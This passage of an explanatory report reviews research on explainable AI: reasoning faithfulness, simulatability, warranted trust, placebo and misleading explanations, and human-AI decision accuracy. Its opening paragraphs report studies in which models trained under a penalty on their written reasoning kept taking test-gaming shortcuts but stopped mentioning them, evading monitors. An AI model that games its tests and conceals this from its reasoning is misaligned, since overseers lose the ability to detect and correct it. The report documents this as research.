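These experiments used hints that a model can follow in one step without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, gave models tasks too hard to complete without written steps. The models had to write out the relevant reasoning, and could hide it only with substantial help. Written reasoning is therefore a better guide to long calculations than to simple influences on an answer, such as a remark about what a professor thinks. Many influences that matter to a refused loan applicant, such as her name or address, are simple.

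Training can make the reasoning even less reliable. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a good grade without completing the task, such as writing code that works only on the tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

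Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating much less, because it used words related to cheating 61% less often. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run, so the 61% drop doesn't mean that 61% of them went unmentioned.

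In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, such words stayed about as common, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, but Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI had reported a similar effect after penalising such reasoning on purpose. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it.

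### Predicting what the model will do

Even a faithful explanation may leave people no better at predicting what the model will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports one of the most careful tests of this ability, which is called simulatability. The 32 participants had backgrounds in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another used census data to judge whether a person had a high income.

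Participants studied examples of a model's inputs and outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They next studied examples with explanations and made predictions again, so that any improvement could be attributed to the explanations. In a second test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted the model's output for an altered version of the case, both with and without an explanation of the original output. The researchers balanced the cases between the model's right and wrong answers so that people couldn't score well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model.

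Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found clear benefits in very few cases. On census data, LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model's output by about 11 percentage points over the two tests combined, but it did not clearly help with film reviews. A method that compared each case with a typical example helped people predict how changes to a case would affect the model's output. With only 32 participants, the study could easily have missed smaller benefits, so it is weak evidence that the other explanations were useless.

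In a larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), 1,150 people studied saliency maps to learn an image classifier's behaviour and then predicted its outputs. The maps helped when the classifier relied on something people could name once they saw it, such as the background behind a husky or a wolf. They did not help people predict its mistakes on a wide range of ordinary photographs. The usual faithfulness scores were also a poor guide to which maps would help, so a developer who picks the method with the best score may not pick the one people learn most from.

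Researchers can test whether a language model's explanation leads people to the right expectations about its answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and if it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), who give this example in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, found that explanations from the leading models of the time often misled people in this way, and that more plausible explanations were no better in this respect. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to longer outputs in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news articles, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. The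 researchers suspect that an explanation can convey a skill, such as choosing what goes into a summary, more easily than which facts a model knows.

Most of what researchers know about people's understanding comes from simple systems. Ma (2024) surveyed studies up to May 2022 in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* and found that most used simple models and few tested explanations of complex models on people without expertise.

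### Feeling that one understands

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate the explanations, and the ratings did not predict which explanations helped. People often misjudge how well they understand something. For *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

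In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in explainable AI. They showed SHAP explanations of individual predictions to people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants rated their understanding of the model before and after answering questions that tested it, and their ratings fell.

These explanations may encourage the illusion because each one covers a single case, so people have to work out for themselves how the model behaves in general. Someone who sees the lender's software subtract a point for a grade 2 postcode and add one for a grade 4 could fairly conclude that higher grades are better. But they would need more cases to learn whether the effect is the same for rich and poor applicants. The effect is the same in the lender's formula, but it might differ in a neural network, and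 the two explanations wouldn't show that.

Researchers who measure understanding with a questionnaire alone will tend to overestimate it. Adding a test question takes little effort, and Chromik and colleagues' results suggest that it can also correct people's opinion of their own understanding.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by using models that need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that a simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. Under Afroogh and colleagues' definitions, a model with a completely faithful and complete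 explanation is no longer a black box.

Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful inputs such as credit histories or criminal records. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
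- someone with more than three previous offences.

For anyone else, it predicts no arrest. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use and whose formula is secret.

Her argument about faithfulness works best against explanations that stand in for a whole model. An explanation of a single output can be exactly right without reproducing the model, as the table of attributions for the loan applicant shows. Her evidence on accuracy also doesn't carry over easily to images and language, where individual pixels and words have little meaning on their own and the most capable models are very large networks.

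Where a readable model is accurate enough, people can see exactly what it computes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people also understand such a model and put it to use. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the formula with its weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The formulas were otherwise equivalent, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what the researchers displayed.

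People who saw the two-input formula were better at predicting the model's prices, which supports Rudin, but they did not follow those prices more closely. The researchers also included apartments with odd layouts, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who saw the formula were worse at spotting and correcting these errors than people who did not, even though the formula showed how much each bathroom added to the price.

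The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself. In a later experiment, they displayed a message pointing out the unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula largely disappeared.

This result counts against the assumption that people who can read a model will catch its mistakes while using it, since a one-line warning about an unusual case helped participants more than a complete and faithful account of the model. It doesn't refute Rudin's argument, because she is mainly concerned with whether people can know what a high-stakes model does, and the participants were online workers pricing apartments they would never buy. An analyst who studied the formula before anyone used it might well ask how it would price a small apartment with three bathrooms.

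## Do explanations make trust match what a system deserves?

People can misjudge a system even when they can read its whole formula, as they did with the oddly laid-out apartments, so a true explanation doesn't guarantee that they will trust the system as much as it deserves. To test whether explanations help, researchers first need a definition that separates deserved trust from other kinds.

### What makes trust warranted

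Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adapt a definition from sociology in which a person trusts a system if she believes it will do a particular thing and accepts being vulnerable to it, meaning she could lose something if it fails. A loan officer who approves applicants because of a score is vulnerable because some of them may default. Distrust is a belief that the system may fail, which leads a person to protect herself, so it is more than a lack of trust.

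What the officer expects of the system is called a contract, even if nobody has written it down. Jacovi and Miller want researchers to state the contract, because trusting a system to keep one contract doesn't mean trusting it to keep another. For example, the officer may trust the score to predict defaults but not to ignore ethnicity. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract, and trust in the system is warranted if that ability causes the trust.

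Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its screens look good. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good screens and good models, so her trust may never let her down. It is still unwarranted, because she would trust a worse model with the same screens just as much. This suggests a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy the system really is, for instance by making its predictions worse.
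3. Measure their trust again.

The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

Calibration is an older idea, which Lee and See used in an influential 2004 account of trust in automation. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The user who likes the screens could have calibrated trust by luck, but that trust would not be warranted.

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe how people infer a system's trustworthiness from cues because they cannot observe it directly. People similarly infer from colourful clothes and constant chatter that a stranger is outgoing. They judge accurately only if relevant cues are available and they notice them and interpret them correctly. An explanation is one such cue. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) separates cues that come from the model, such as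 explanations and accuracy figures, from those that come from the organisations around it. For example, an auditor's certificate may persuade people who have never used the system.

Jacovi and Miller set two conditions for an explanation to create warranted trust. The person must understand how the system actually reaches its decisions, and that process must match their idea of how the task should be done. Someone with no such idea can't gain warranted trust this way, however simple the model is, but they can still gain it from the system's track record.

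Their definition also creates a problem for experiments, because it implies that people with nothing to lose are not trusting the system. They examined seven text datasets that researchers often use to test explanations of language systems. Only two or three involved both enough reading to make people depend on the system and some harm if it was wrong.

### Why more trust is the wrong goal

DARPA asked for "appropriate" trust, but papers on explainable AI often aim only to increase trust. Jacovi and Miller argue that explanations should also increase distrust of an untrustworthy system. Suppose a bank tries two kinds of explanation on two scoring systems, one accurate and one little better than chance. Its loan officers then rate their trust from 1 to 5.

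| | Accurate system | Poor system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Explanation A | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Explanation B | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Explanation A produces the most trust, but the officers still can't tell the systems apart. Only explanation B makes trust match what each system deserves, even though it lowers trust on average. If the bank had tested only the accurate system, A and B would have looked equally good.

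### Adding an explanation

Many experiments add an explanation to an unchanged system and measure whether trust rises. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in the text. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

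The results also differed between studies by much more than chance would produce. Based on the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 0.4. They describe a study in Vienna in which residents helped design an app that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference to the residents, who trusted the app mostly because they believed researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

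Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the trust was warranted. Atf and Lewis include both "trust enforcement", in which someone wins people's trust with selected information, and "trust empowerment", in which people receive all the relevant information and decide for themselves. Either would raise the correlation. Jacovi and Miller cite a medical example in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

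Studies of behaviour also disagree with each other. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies. Attempts to make people's reliance more appropriate, with explanations or by other means, had positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

### Empty explanations

In a 1978 experiment, researchers asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researchers had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when told the researchers were in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the researchers said they had to make copies, which is not a reason to go first.

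*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with a dieting app. Thirty people used the app to choose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. It recommended a salad for lunch, even though she disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw real ones, which described how the app worked out the mother's calorie needs and how certain each recommendation was.

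| Participants (out of 10) who | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw the placebo trusted the app almost as much as those who saw real explanations, and slightly more of them felt they understood it. But the groups were tiny, and all the participants had a background in IT. One of the placebo texts also had some content, because it assured people that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in the placebo group who chose the salad all said they wanted the best result for the mother. The group without explanations didn't get this assurance, which may account for part of the difference between it and the placebo group.

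Empty explanations don't always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers, with advice from an AI. Some people saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI had reached its answer. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. Perhaps this is because people can dispute a reason why a song should win, but not a statement that an algorithm needs to know someone's age.

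### Misleading explanations

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested explanations that leave out what people most need to know. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to decide who is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, and most wanted it to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates.

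Next, they generated three simplified sets of rules as explanations, each of which gave the same answer as the model in 97% to 99% of cases. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules, which use race and gender | 9% |
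| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

An explanation can match a model this closely without mentioning race because other facts, such as a postcode, can be proxies for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation could mislead people in this way even if it matched the model in every case.

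The model was the same throughout, so its trustworthiness can't explain why trust ranged from 10% to 88% across the groups of students who saw explanations. Each group had only about ten students, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent misplaced trust.

The researchers also let six other students explore the model by asking for explanations that treated race or gender separately. Only one trusted it. This suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can choose what to ask, though six students are too few to be sure.

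### Changing the system

Unlike these experiments, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) made the system better or worse, as Jacovi and Miller's test requires. People labeled 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with the help of a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The worst classifier was a copy of the best, trained with the labels swapped. Some people saw no explanation, while others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that most influenced the classifier or words picked at random. The 286 people whose answers counted rated their trust from 1 to 5.

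| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| **Fall from best to worst** | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0.7** |

People trusted the better classifiers more even without explanations, so some of their trust was warranted. The gap in trust between the best and worst classifiers was slightly smaller with faithful highlights than without them, whereas it would have been larger if the highlights had helped. Each group had only about 32 people, so the differences between groups may be due to chance, but they show no sign of the promised improvement.

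The study also recorded how often people gave up a right answer because the classifier disagreed. With the best classifier, they did so in 6% of possible cases without explanations, 17% with random highlights and 36% with faithful ones. People who saw faithful highlights said they trusted this classifier less but gave in to its mistakes more often. However, it made so few mistakes that each person had only about one chance to give in, and the pattern did not appear with the other two classifiers. Papenmeier and colleagues call the results on this measure ambiguous.

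Anyone who reversed the worst classifier's answers would have been right 97% of the time, so in one sense it was as useful as the best. Jacovi and Miller argue that an explanation can make a system more trustworthy by showing when it is right and when it is wrong. Highlighted words did not do this, since people rated the worst classifier as much less predictable than the best whether or not they saw the highlights.

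These explanations were very simple. Most people can also tell for themselves whether a tweet is offensive, so they could judge the classifier by its mistakes. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, similarly found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's trust more than its reported confidence did. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Until then she has no mistakes to go by, so an explanation might matter more to her.

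### Answers from language models

People who ask a language model a question often can't tell whether the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional assistant. They picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half the answers each person saw were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

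Here, an explanation means details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. But in a preliminary study, 9 of 16 people thought ChatGPT's responses described, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers.

The table shows the share of answers that people accepted and their rating, from 1 to 7, of how well the response justified its answer.

| Answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Rating when right | Rating when wrong |
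|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 6.0 | 5.4 |

Without any support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because hard questions like these tend to have tempting wrong answers. Explanations made people accept both kinds of answer more often. People also rated explanations of wrong answers as highly as explanations of right ones, so the explanations convinced them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

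Sources did make people accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often, as warranted trust in individual answers should. The effect was modest, since people with sources alone still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they ended up right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that useless or broken ones might only make a response look more trustworthy.

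Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One gave the answer that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Since there were only three such questions, something else about them could account for the difference. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, the contradiction was a relevant and available cue, but most people either didn't notice it or didn't act on it. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them.

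### When lower trust is a success

Rudin and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, argue that readable models may create distrust as well as trust, because they let people decide which is appropriate. By this reasoning, an explanation that lowers trust by exposing a system's limits has succeeded.

An explanation can lower trust because it exposes a system's limits or because it is confusing. Researchers can tell which by testing both a good system and a bad one. Exposing limits should lower trust mainly in the bad system, while confusion could lower trust in either.

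In the tweet experiment, the loss of trust looks more like confusion. Faithful highlights lowered trust in the best classifier as much as random highlights did, even though that classifier had the fewest limits to expose. Faithful highlights did not clearly lower trust in the other two. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expected the classifier to reason like a person, and that both kinds of highlight disappointed them.

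Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, similarly found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate it had been while they used it. They were wrong to distrust it if they needed it to be right about similar images, but if they needed it to work in new conditions, a strange explanation might have been a good reason for doubt, as with the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk.

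The bail experiment is the defenders' best evidence. Students who saw the explanation that included race and gender distrusted the model as much as those who read its actual rules, and the reasons they gave were mainly about race and gender, so their distrust is hard to attribute to confusion. However, the experiment didn't include a fair model, so it can't show whether an honest explanation would have preserved trust in a good system. The students also knew beforehand what a bail model should ignore, whereas few people have a view on which pixels or words a neural network should use.

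## Do people decide better when the AI explains itself?

People can trust an AI system as much as it deserves and still make bad decisions with its help. An explanation might also show a loan officer something she had missed in an application without changing how much she trusts the system. So researchers also count how many decisions people get right, and whether explanations appear to help depends heavily on what they compare that number with.

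### Advice alone, and the AI alone

People should at least decide better with explained advice than with advice alone. Complementary performance, where person and AI together do better than either alone, is harder to achieve. A bank that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to pay officers to review an AI's decisions unless the officers and the AI together achieved complementary performance. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that the law, ethics or safety may require a person to decide. In that case, an explanation that helps the person decide better than they would with advice alone is worth having, even if the AI would do better by itself.

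Papers often report that people did better with explained advice than with no help at all, which is a much weaker result. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) collects earlier studies of this kind.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Judging from census data whether someone has a high income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
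| Pricing apartments (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

People decided better with explained AI advice in every case, but the AI alone did better than they did. People may have improved just by following the advice more often, so the figures don't show that the explanations helped anyone judge when to follow it.

### Experiments with members of the public

Alufaisan and colleagues tested both standards with 300 online workers. Half of them used census data to judge whether a person had a high income, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's answer, and 50 saw the answer with an explanation. The explanation was a short if-then rule listing a few facts about the person that were enough on their own to determine the AI's answer. Everyone judged 50 cases and could expect to score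 50% by guessing.

On the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people did better with its answers than without them. Adding the rules made no statistically significant difference. On the reoffending task, the AI was right 69% of the time and people working alone 64%. Neither the AI's answers nor the rules significantly improved people's accuracy. Of the 200 people who had the AI's advice, only 14 were more accurate than the AI on the same cases, and ten of those had seen no explanations.

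The groups were large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The AI was also better than most people at both tasks, so they had few of its mistakes to correct.

Bansal and colleagues removed this second obstacle by choosing cases on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. For the reviews, the researchers paid a bonus for scoring above 90%, so copying the AI was not enough to earn it.

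One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, or marked the words for and against it in different colours. For the logic questions, they were short written arguments based on a preparation book.

People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence figure did better on all three tasks than either people alone or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, they got 89% right, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. People who also saw highlighted words got 88%, and no kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong.

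The explanations may have had little to add because participants also saw the AI's confidence. The AI got eight of the 50 reviews wrong in each set, and seven of those eight were among the 25 on which it was least confident. Anyone who relied on the AI when it was confident and read carefully when it was not would have carefully read nearly all the reviews it got wrong. Bansal and colleagues' comparison is therefore a stricter test of explanations than a comparison with the AI's answer alone. It is also fair, since most systems can produce a confidence figure, although the figure often needs adjusting to match how often the system is right.

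One of the researchers replaced the automatic highlights with convincing phrases picked by hand, but these better explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked phrases still called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

### Factory workers and radiologists

Online workers judging beer reviews may have little interest in an explanation and little knowledge to check it against. The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), whose participants did tasks from their own jobs.

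At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. Everyone saw the AI's score for each image, from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 meant the AI had flagged a possible problem. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the image that had led the AI to flag one.

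The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty images people caught and the share of sound images they passed. This measure gives the few faulty images as much weight as the many sound ones.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory: defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
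| Factory: AI's mistakes overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiology: X-rays with lesions caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Radiology: AI's mistakes overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

In both experiments, people with heatmaps clearly did better than people with the score alone, and they took no longer. They may also have achieved complementary performance, but this is less certain. People with heatmaps beat the AI by 0.7 points in the factory and 1.6 points in radiology, but the researchers tested the difference between the two displays for significance, not the difference between people and the AI. Nobody worked without the AI, so the experiments didn't measure how well the workers or radiologists would have done alone.

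The radiologists' advantage over the AI also depends on the measure. Based on the figures in the table, the AI must have cleared about 93% of the healthy X-rays, and the radiologists with heatmaps about 77%. Counting every X-ray equally, the AI was right about 90% of the time and these radiologists about 79%. They did better than the AI only if missing a lesion is much worse than a false alarm, which is a reasonable view in medicine. The heatmaps reduced false alarms but didn't help radiologists find more lesions, and radiologists who had them overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes.

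The factory result is more solid, because the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI on both measures. But the AI seems to have made only about five mistakes on the 200 boards, so the figures for how often workers overruled those mistakes are based on very few images.

What the comparison group saw matters too. A worker who saw only a score of 60 knew that the AI had flagged a possible defect somewhere on the board, but had to search for it, while the heatmap showed where it was. The heatmap therefore gave the worker more information, although Senoner and colleagues argue that it added none from the AI's perspective, since the score was the same. A plain circle around the suspected defect might have helped as much. When the researchers repeated the factory task with online workers with no experience of it, the heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the factory workers'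 7.7. This suggests that much of the benefit came from knowing where to look, which requires little expertise.

### What the experiments show when pooled

Meta-analyses combine experiments by converting each result to a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, the spread was about 11 percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.09 would be about one percentage point.

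Two meta-analyses compared AI advice that came with an explanation with advice alone: *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis covered people working with AI in general, whether or not the AI gave explanations. Its successor, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), does the same for generative AI and uses AI agents to find new papers and extract the results. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

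| Meta-analysis | Papers | Against people alone | Against advice alone | Against the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | +0.59 | +0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | – |
| Haag | 27 | +0.52 | +0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 74 | +0.64 | – | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 | +0.53 | – | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

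AI advice makes people considerably more accurate, but adding explanations improves their accuracy very little further. Haag's estimate of this added benefit, 0.09, is based on 7,706 participants. It is barely statistically significant and may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants. The benefit was 0.28 in high-risk experiments, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk experiments, where it was not statistically significant.

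Even if the average effect is near zero, explanations could help a great deal in some settings and do harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues calculated from the variation between experiments that the true effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Haag found less variation, and most of it came from five unusual results. The type of explanation didn't account for the variation. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. All of Haag's experiments used tasks with a right and a wrong answer, and he counted advice with a confidence figure as advice without an explanation.

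In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, people working with an AI did not perform significantly better or worse in experiments with explanations than in those without. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI alone when people were better at the task (effect size +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). The researchers suggest focusing less on explanations and more on whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

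In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People got 81% of bird photographs right alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, which is lower than the AI's own score. People who are good at a task may also be better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

In the 2026 analysis, AI that explained itself was associated with larger gains over people working alone. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, and the experiments with explanations may also have had more accurate AI or easier tasks. The researchers tested many such associations without correcting for their number, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments.

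### Separating the answer from the explanation

Some recent experiments measure the two effects directly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles, each a grid of patterns with one panel missing. Each person first answered alone, then could change the answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap or a few sentences from a language model.

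| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident, and adding an explanation raised only their confidence. In a second experiment with the same kind of puzzle and groups of 20, people got about 25% right alone and between 54% and 61% right with the AI. No form of explanation did significantly better than the answer by itself.

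The same researchers found the opposite with LSAT questions. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, above the AI's 60%. With the explanations, people accepted more of the AI's right answers (89% compared with 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% compared with 28%). Expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study raised accuracy to only 55.5%.

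This is one of the largest benefits of explanations in these experiments, but each group had only 20 people. None of them answered without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether people and the AI did better together than either would alone. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot study, unaided people answered 67% of their LSAT questions correctly, so the participants here might have done better alone than with the AI's answer and no explanation.

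In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to everyday work. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's reply to a student was effective praise. The AI, a version of GPT-4, was right 80% of the time. Some of its answers came with written reasons, some with highlighted phrases and some with both. The table leaves out the highlights, which had no significant effect on accuracy either.

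| | No AI | AI's answer | Answer and written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors: correct | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Public: correct | 71% | 74% | 75% |
| Tutors: wrong where the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| Public: wrong where the AI was wrong | 54% | 76% | 80% |
| Tutors: seconds per reply | 6.7 | 5.9 | 10.3 |
| Public: seconds per reply | 7.2 | 6.9 | 11.9 |

Neither group was as accurate as the AI. Written reasons made both groups more likely to repeat its mistakes and did not significantly improve their accuracy. The tutors did slightly worse than the public overall, mainly because they rejected more of the AI's right answers.

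### Explanations that people can check

Explanations help on some tasks and not on others, and several researchers have tried to work out why. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation leads to complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, only to the extent that it lets the person check the AI's answer.

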